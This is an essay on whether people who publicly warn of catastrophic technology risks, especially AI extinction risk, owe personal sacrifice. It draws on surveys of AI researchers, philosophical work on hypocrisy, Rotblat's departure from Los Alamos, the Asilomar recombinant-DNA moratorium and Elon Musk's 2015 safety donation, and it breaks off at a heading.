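# What People Who Publicly Warn of Catastrophic Technology Risks Are Expected to Do Themselves

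## The claim that a warning commits the speaker to act

Since the 1940s, scientists and engineers have occasionally warned the public that a technology they knew well could cause death on an enormous scale. Physicists did so about nuclear weapons, molecular biologists (more cautiously) about genetic engineering, climate scientists about fossil fuels, and AI researchers about machines that would outperform people at every task. Some listeners respond with evidence about the technology, while others say that anyone who believed such a warning would do more than give talks, sign letters or make a donation. They expect the speaker to resign, spend their savings, or at least stop living like everybody else.

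The most serious of these warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent control of humanity by machines would count even if people survived, but a war that killed a billion people probably would not if the survivors could rebuild.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). They described much the same danger, but on the "you would do more" view only Coxon had acted as if he meant it, because he gave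 up his job and Hubinger did not.

### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the challenge runs roughly as follows:

1. The speaker says that a technology may well kill everyone, and soon.
2. Anyone who believed that would make large personal sacrifices to prevent it.
3. The speaker has made only small ones.
4. So the speaker does not believe it.

Most of the trouble comes from the word "would" in the second premise, which can be read in two ways. It can be a prediction about how believers behave, which leads to the intended conclusion that the speaker is insincere. It can also be a standard for how believers ought to behave, and then the natural conclusion is that the speaker believes the warning but fails to live up to it. A critic cannot make both charges at once, because someone who does not believe that everyone may die has no such belief to live up to. In practice, critics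 often also use the argument to tell an audience that it need not listen.

The challenge conflates three questions: whether the speaker is sincere (believes the warning), whether an audience will find the speaker credible (trust the warning and act on it), and what the speaker owes. An audience may readily believe a fraud and ignore a sincere speaker, and either speaker may owe a great deal. None of the three answers settles whether the warning is true.

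The second premise looks weak as a prediction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. There has been no sign that half of Americans have reorganised their lives in response. It is fair to object that answering a poll takes no effort and may not express a full belief, and that a warning under one's own name is a more serious act. Still, many people smoke while fully accepting the evidence on lung cancer, and nobody concludes that they are lying about their beliefs.

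Making a sacrifice is stronger evidence about a speaker's sincerity than not making one. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because most people without the belief would not give up so much to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten researchers who sincerely fear AI would resign over it, and that one in a thousand who do not fear it would resign and claim to fear it. A resignation then multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by a hundred, while staying in the job multiplies them by only about 0.9. Inaction would count heavily against a speaker only if nearly every sincere believer acted, which the argument simply assumes.

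Whether inconsistency damages a speaker's credibility is an empirical question, separate from what the speaker is obliged to do. Audiences may judge speakers harshly for inconsistency even where it proves little, and psychologists have run experiments on this with climate advocates. The question of obligation is harder, and the answer depends first on what the speaker has said.

### How stated risks differ

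A stated risk is what the speaker said could happen, how likely they said it was, and by when. Speakers also differ in how confident they are in their own figures.

The broadest evidence on what AI researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled them four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (English wording from the 2023 round,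 as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures resemble Hubinger's, but he was speaking only of extinction within ten years. The survey question also includes a lasting loss of human power, and its general version sets no deadline. A respondent who sees a 10% chance of disaster by 2200 gives the same number as Hubinger but disagrees with him about nearly everything that matters for deciding how to spend next year.

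The forecast dates vary with how the question is worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked a similar question, when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that readers should take the percentages as rough estimates. She also answers the suspicion that worried people were more likely to fill in the form. The invitation did not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the sample was not packed with campaigners, but it also means that some of the numbers rest on very little thought. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for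 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the questions take the existential-risk perspective for granted. He declined to answer them, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported after the 2023 round. Grace's check on who took part does not address his objection.

Other groups give quite different answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a median estimate of around 50% before the speakers began, though its members had chosen to attend. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

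Individual warnings vary at least as widely. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Paul Christiano, a prominent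 AI safety researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

In the "you would do more" argument, a believer is someone convinced that the end is coming. That description fits Soares much better than it fits the typical survey respondent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the latest round, 34% would have felt most hopeful with faster progress over the next five years and 34% with slower progress. A much larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research. A person can without contradiction put a terrible outcome at one in ten,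 expect things to go well, and go on building AI, though these beliefs alone don't settle whether it is right to do so.

### "A 10% chance within ten years" and "cannot be ruled out"

Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance of extinction, amounts to 830 million expected deaths in a world of about 8.3 billion people, not counting the generations that would never be born. Spread evenly over ten years, that chance is a little over 1% a year. Someone who gives this estimate is saying that the technology falls far short of ordinary safety standards. IDM notes that many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require action, and the expert study it was describing counted an event with as few as a million deaths as a catastrophe. A speaker who gives Hubinger's figure and then opposes every serious precaution needs to explain why.

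"Cannot be ruled out" does not specify how likely a danger is. The phrase applies whether the probability is one half or one in a million, and even at one in a million, a danger that would kill everyone alive has 8,300 expected deaths. A speaker who uses the phrase mainly takes on a duty to find out more. That means supporting research that would narrow the range, saying what evidence would change the assessment, and not telling people that the technology is safe. Christiano's phrase is somewhere in between. He says that the danger is close and large enough to matter, which is a reason for urgency, but listeners can't use the phrase to check whether his conduct matches it.

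A 10% estimate also doesn't commit the speaker to everything critics demand. Critics often ask whether the person still pays into a pension. At 10% within ten years, the speaker still has a 90% chance of needing one, and the money would be no use to anyone after extinction, so saving for old age is consistent with the warning. Soares, who thinks extinction is more likely than not, would find that question harder to answer, depending on when he expects it. A better test is whether the speaker passes up easy ways to lower the risk.

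Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that such claims cannot be proved or disproved, according to Scripps News. She has a point even when the claim includes a probability. If Hubinger is right, humanity has a 90% chance of reaching 2036, so reaching it would count only slightly against him. Critics can check a forecaster's predictions about earlier steps, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, so a speaker who gives a probability and a date ought to offer some of those too.

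### Where a duty to act could come from

A belief about danger does not create a duty by itself. Moral philosophers and professional codes supply three sources.

The duty of beneficence is a duty to prevent harm because one can, whoever caused it. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that a passer-by who can pull a drowning child from a shallow pond ought to do it, even if it means getting their clothes wet. A duty from contribution is a duty to stop or repair harm because one helped to cause it or profits from it. For example, a factory owner whose plant has leaked solvent into a town's wells must stop the leak and pay for clean water, even if a richer neighbour could pay more easily. A professional duty comes with a person's role. A structural engineer who finds a crack in a bridge must report it, even if another firm built the bridge and the client would rather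 wait.

Hubinger is able to help, works for a company that builds the systems he fears, and holds a job whose purpose is to make them safe. Only the first of these is true of a poll respondent who has never worked in technology. "You would do more" is therefore a much stronger thing to say to Hubinger than to a worried member of the public, because of his position more than the size of his estimate.

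An appeal to beneficence can also demand almost limitless sacrifice. If extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, an act that lowered its probability by one in a million would save 8,300 lives in expectation. On Singer's strong principle, that we should prevent what is bad unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, hardly any personal sacrifice would be too great. Liam Murphy replied to such demands in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person owes a fair share of the common effort and does not have to make up for everyone who gives nothing. But the argument's empirical assumption is weaker than its moral one, because few people know that a given sacrifice would lower the risk by one in a million, or at all. A careful researcher who resigns may leave a less careful one in charge, which may raise the risk. A proportionate response is personal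 action that fits, in kind and in the sacrifice it involves, the stated risk, the speaker's power to reduce it and the speaker's part in causing it. Such a response requires some reason to think that the act would help, as well as a stated risk.

People can give four things: money, work, position and public voice. Elon Musk gave money to AI safety research in 2015. A researcher who switches from making models more capable to studying how to control them gives work. Coxon gave up a position, and Hinton used his public voice when he spoke on the BBC. One of these cannot always replace another. A professional duty to report a hazard requires speaking up, and giving money does not fulfil it. People who have contributed to the risk must first stop, or at least change their work. The duty of beneficence is more flexible. It requires whatever does the most good, which for a person with no technical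 training may well be giving money.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Hypocrisy, the usual charge against people whose conduct doesn't match their warnings, applies to fewer cases than critics suppose. A person is hypocritical if they demand that others meet a standard, or blame them for breaking it, without trying to meet it themselves. Philosophers writing about hypocrisy have mostly asked why hypocrites seem to lose the standing to blame, meaning the right to have their criticism taken seriously as blame.

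In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming someone commits a person to examining his own conduct by the same standard. The hypocrite does not do this, and so protects himself from criticism to which he exposes others, as if his interests counted for more than theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller also appeal to equality in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018). They describe the hypocrite as disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking a norm, with no good reason for the difference. He thereby rejects the equality of persons on which the right to blame rests. He forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm, though he may still blame them for breaking other norms. It follows that someone who falls short but reproaches himself as readily as others is not a hypocrite. Hubinger, who works on aligning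 AI, comes close to this. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he wrote that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend) and were not clearly on track for one.

G. A. Cohen distinguished two retorts to a critic in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). "Look who's talking" means that the critic has done the same or worse. "You are involved in it yourself" means that the critic helped to bring about what he condemns. An AI company employee who condemns the race to build superintelligence is open to the second retort even if he has never been careless in his own work. Cohen was clear that both retorts challenge the critic's right to condemn, not the truth of the criticism.

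A warner's inconsistency does not make the warning false, just as a doctor who smokes is still right that cigarettes are harmful. But some warnings about AI rely on testimony, which listeners have to take on trust, and signs of insincerity do weaken that evidence. When Coxon reports that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, listeners must rely mostly on his honesty. Hinton's 10% figure is similar because, by his own account, he used no method to reach it, so it is only as reliable as his judgement. Listeners don't need to trust the author of a published argument about why trained systems may not keep the goals their makers intended, because they can check the reasoning themselves.

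Reporting a danger and blaming people for it are different acts, and the theories of standing concern only blame. Hubinger's estimate is a report. He demands nothing of anyone in it, so he cannot be failing a demand that he makes of others, although he may still be failing a duty. Coxon did blame the companies when he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He had left both by then, so "look who's talking" no longer applies, but "you are involved in it yourself" still partly applies because he spent three years training their models. A speaker can also ask for a rule that would bind everyone, himself included. Someone who votes for a higher tax is not a hypocrite for declining to send the treasury extra money before the law passes, because he is arguing that everyone should pay. An AI developer who calls for a limit on all developers can use the same defence against the charge of hypocrisy,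 but it does not solve the factory owner's problem, which is that the plant is still leaking.

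## Physicists and geneticists who stopped their own work, 1944 to 1976

Two groups of twentieth-century scientists faced the factory owner's problem in their own research. Physicists building the atomic bomb came to fear what it would lead to, and late in 1944 one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. Thirty years later, geneticists who had learned to join DNA from different species agreed to put off some of the experiments they were best placed to do. Both outcomes are known, so we can ask what stopping achieved as well as what it showed about the people who stopped.

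### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He had already worked out that splitting uranium might make a bomb, and he agonised over whether to pursue it. He decided to do so after Germany conquered Poland. He reasoned that if Hitler might get such a bomb, only the threat of being bombed in the same way would deter him from using it. In January 1944 Rotblat joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the American-led Manhattan Project was designing the bomb.

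Rotblat's essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), a long extract of which is online as *Rotblat Account*, explains why he left. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that this was a betrayal of an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he foresaw an arms race between East and West. The Americans were taking so long, even with all their resources, that Rotblat stopped believing Germany could build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he had no reason left to be at Los Alamos and asked to go home.

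Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and they stayed. The reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others hoped that it would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This account rests on Rotblat's recollection of people he disagreed with, but it is plausible. It counts against the idea that sincere believers act on their beliefs, since few doubt that these physicists had feared Germany.

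Before Rotblat left, security officers compiled a dossier claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could show that its dates were wrong, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving and, according to The New York Review of Books, threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

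The magazine that published Joseph Rotblat's essay about his resignation in 1985 announced that he was telling the story for the first time. Four years later he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had not wanted to talk about it and wrote the essay only after an editor pressed him (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). For forty years the public did not know why he had resigned, so they could not take his resignation as evidence of how dangerous he thought nuclear weapons were.

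His motives may also have been more mixed than the essay suggests. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), by his biographer Andrew Brown, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's moral account, "but no less noble". Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick brought him the news about Germany in October 1944. Sherwin doubted the date because the American mission found direct evidence only later, though Chadwick may have had earlier intelligence. Rotblat's worry about Tola was also real, and in 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her. A resignation is weaker evidence of belief when the person had other reasons to go. Still, John Holdren's *Retrospective* describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Patrick Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* notes that a few others, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to join at all.

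### The objectors who stayed

The best-organised opposition came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a secret report (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They wrote that they were obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", which made theirs a professional duty like a bridge engineer's.

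The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because the basic physics was widely known and Russia probably had uranium. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first bomb was revealed, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. Only an international agreement could prevent the race, and a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust needed to reach one. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was out of reach, it recommended keeping the bomb secret to delay the race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which bore out the warning that the American monopoly would not last.

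Franck and colleagues also anticipated the retort "you are involved in it yourself". They conceded that it might seem strange for the scientists who had started the project to be reluctant to use the bomb. They answered that they had built it out of fear that Germany would build one. A military censor inked out the next sentence. Alex Wellerstein deciphered it in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). He read it as expressing a fear that other nations would see the United States as a new Germany, though he was unsure of one word.

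Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, bore more responsibility for the bomb than most. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. He then circulated a petition to the President. Its first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked the United States not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. The final text, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

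Neither document changed the decision. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that when Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save and arguing that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

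The petition also failed. Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Groves held it until August, and an assistant of Stimson's then filed it away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). President Truman never saw it, nor did he see a poll of the Chicago scientists in which only 15% wanted the most effective military use of the bomb and 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender (*Unexpected Opposition*).

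### What leaving and staying cost, and what they changed

By August 1945 both courses had failed. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay a project that employed more than 100,000 people, and the objectors had no way to make anyone listen. They never threatened to stop work, and by then the threat would have been weak because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb.

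The scientists who stayed and signed Szilard's moderate petition may have suffered more than Rotblat, who left. Rotblat went straight back to a good post in Liverpool, where Chadwick was glad to have him. He remained under suspicion, though, and the United States refused to let him back in until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves tried to build a case against Szilard for breaching security and failed. The petition's junior signatories had less protection than a famous physicist. Most of them left weapons work, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to do it. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition online, found later lists in the archives that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates their jobs had ended. He infers that officials used the lists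 to retaliate.

Unlike Rotblat, the objectors also had a dated document, the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, got permission to publish a censored version in 1946, while scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. It showed that the objectors had seen the political problem before Hiroshima. Congress created a civilian commission that year, though the report was only a small part of the campaign. Franck's committee became the nucleus of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed Rotblat's essay four decades later.

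Rotblat's influence came from what he did after the war. Horrified by the bombing of Japan, he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave nuclear physics for medicine. The move was a sacrifice. Chadwick warned him that the Royal Society would never elect him a fellow if he took a chair at a London medical college, and Brown reports that it did not elect him until he was 86. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat. Rotblat worked out from an analysis of the dust that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, which made it far dirtier than the public had been told, and he published his findings despite official opposition.

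The following year he signed the manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which said that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". This was an existential risk warning of the "cannot be ruled out" form. Rotblat then did what someone who gives such a warning should do, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, which first met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 and brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss arms control. He worked on them for the rest of his life, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

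Admirers credit Pugwash with helping to make possible the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography, counts Rotblat among the few physicists who changed what governments did about disarmament. The extent of that influence is hard to judge, because governments had their own reasons to sign. But it is much easier to argue that Pugwash had influence than that Rotblat's resignation did. Whatever influence he had through Pugwash also came without a public sacrifice, because for most of those years his audience did not know why he had left Los Alamos.

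These physicists disagreed about what a scientist's professional responsibility includes. Oppenheimer's advice to Teller limited it to doing the science well. Franck's committee thought it included telling those in power what the science would lead to. Rotblat went further and wanted to decide for himself how his work was applied, which meant choosing a field whose applications he could accept. He also told Sherwin that he felt a special responsibility because he had begun the bomb research in Liverpool on his own initiative, which explains why he asked more of himself than of physicists whom others had recruited. Still, he wrote at the end of his essay that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

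### The geneticists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard of the plan and telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread. Berg could not rule out a danger, so he postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much simpler way of copying foreign genes in bacteria, and many laboratories would clearly soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed. Their colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

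He and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published their answer in July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces from different sources). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

1. giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins that those strains did not already carry, or combining resistances in ways not found in nature;
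2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, such as a bacterial plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome).

The signatories also advised caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria, because the DNA might contain tumour virus sequences, but they did not ask for a halt. All other work could go on. The deferral was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

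About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and about sixteen journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Some precautions were physical, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms at low air pressure. Others were biological. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for any harm, which seems to have helped them focus. Participants continued to rule out a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. Only a handful voted against the final statement.

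The full deferral had lasted about seven months. NIH used the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and issued its own guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment and banned some outright, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Some researchers waited longer than these dates suggest, because the weakened bacteria they needed did not exist in 1975 and took more than a year to develop. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were small.

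### Why the moratorium held

No laboratory is known to have broken the 1974 deferral. Unlike Rotblat, the signatories could solve the problem of replaceability. When one physicist leaves a large project, he loses his influence over it and somebody else does his work, but if all the leading laboratories wait, none falls behind. The signatories were the researchers most likely to do the experiments, and Cohen controlled a key plasmid, which he sent only to colleagues who promised not to use it for the riskiest experiments. Most American laboratories also depended on the same funder.

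The sacrifice was also small, since nobody had to resign, most research continued, and those who waited could expect to do their experiments later. There was no war on, either. Physicists had tried something similar in 1939, when Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their results on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Even before that, according to the British scientific adviser Lord Cherwell in Groves and Lindemann's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1945), Szilard had advocated a pact among scientists not to help put chain reactions to lethal use. By 1944 secrecy rules prevented most of those who might have joined such a pact from discussing it, and the decision belonged to a government that wanted the weapon.

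The geneticists' restraint was proportionate to their warning. They claimed only that some experiments might be dangerous, stopped those experiments, and arranged to find out more. But since the hazards turned out to be small, the moratorium can't be credited with preventing a disaster. It is also weak evidence about whether the geneticists would have given up something much more valuable, for much longer, if the danger had been confirmed.

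### The case against Asilomar

Critics at the time objected that the people with most to gain had judged their own research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright broadened this charge in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that by treating the issue as one of laboratory safety, the scientists kept control of it and headed off outside regulation. The organisers had left biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

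Berg replied in *Meetings that changed the world* (2008), an article in *Nature*, that the organisers had deliberately limited the agenda because they had only a few days and the safety of experiments that people wanted to do that year was urgent. This is a good reason for not settling the ethics of human genetic engineering in 1975, when nobody could do it, but a less convincing one for leaving out weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect, so the subject may have seemed closed, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. A meeting in California could hardly have stopped that programme, but the participants could have said publicly that containment rules were no protection against people who wanted to cause harm.

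Estimating the hazards took expertise, as defenders of the narrow membership say, but how much risk a laboratory's neighbours should bear was a separate question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents who were not experts in the field. After months of hearings the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards. Lay people could evidently handle the question, and the delay did the universities no lasting damage.

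Watson, by contrast, soon regretted signing the letter and came to think that the effort had wasted time on an imaginary danger. He was right that the danger was small, but no one had the evidence to show it in 1974.

### How far the cases carry over to a commercial race

Money was already entering the field during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. In 1977, when several groups were racing to copy the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the episode suggests that rules academics had followed easily became harder to keep once they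 were competing to be first with a valuable product. Berg doubted that Asilomar could be repeated. In his 2008 article, he pointed out that most of the researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas by 2008 many worked for companies that put commercial interests first.

A closer test for the AI race came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Like Berg's letter, it asked for a temporary halt to a specified kind of work. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused. Most of the signatories did not run the work they wanted stopped, and the companies had no common funder that could penalise those that carried on. Later commitments by AI companies to slow down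 if others do are meant to assure each company that it will not slow down alone, but they will achieve little unless somebody can check that the others have slowed.

Rotblat's example applies more directly to AI, because an employee can leave a company as he left Los Alamos, and some AI researchers have. Losing a few scarce specialists probably hurts a company more than losing one physicist hurt the Manhattan Project, but the company can usually hire others. Unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it, people who leave can also explain why immediately, which Rotblat could not do for decades.

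## Elon Musk's 2015 gift and the size of a donation

Most people who fear a technology don't work in the field and so can't resign from it, but they can pay for work that might make it safer. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. He did not own an AI company then, but he does now. He still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and he is the richest person in the world. His record therefore raises the questions of how much someone who gives such a warning should donate, and whether donations can make up for building the technology.

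### The warning and the gift

On 24 October 2014, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk about AI. He answered that it was "probably" our biggest existential threat, "if I had to guess", according to the longer quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, and compared AI developers to the man in the stories who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. Reporters put less emphasis on his uncertainty. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms".

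In his statement, Musk ranked AI above other dangers and asked for care, but he gave no probability or date. The largest of several existential threats may still be unlikely. It would be unfair to judge his 2015 gift against the percentages he gave ten years later.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then less than a year old, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. (Its better-known letter asking for a pause came eight years later.) The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk said he was committing $10 million because he agreed with the signatories. Galef (2015) announced the gift on FLI's website on 22 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.

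FLI named the first-round winners in July. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that nearly 300 teams had applied and that 37 were to share about $7 million over up to three years. Three projects aimed to have AI systems learn what people want by observing their behavior. Others dealt with explaining a system's decisions, keeping weapons under human control, and the economic effects of AI. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer AI Impacts' questions about extinction, won a grant to study how a system can notice that it is failing to cope with a new situation. FLI kept back $4 million of Musk's money for whatever looked most promising later.

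The field was tiny. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Bloomberg that all investment until then had gone into making AI systems more intelligent (Carrier Management, 2015). One of the grants, worth £1 million, went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would allow the Oxford institute to become the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

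Forbes put Musk's wealth at $11.9 billion in February 2015, up from $8.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *What Is Elon Musk's Net Worth?*. His $10 million gift was therefore about 0.08% of what he owned, equivalent to $84 for a family with savings of $100,000. It was also roughly one day's gain, since his fortune had grown by an average of $9.6 million a day over the previous year. Most of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, which he could not have sold in bulk without weakening his control of the companies, but he could easily have afforded $10 million. Forbes estimated his fortune at $1.1 trillion on 13 June 2026, according to NewsNation's *What is Elon Musk's net worth?*, and the same share of that would be more than $900 million.

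### How much would have been enough

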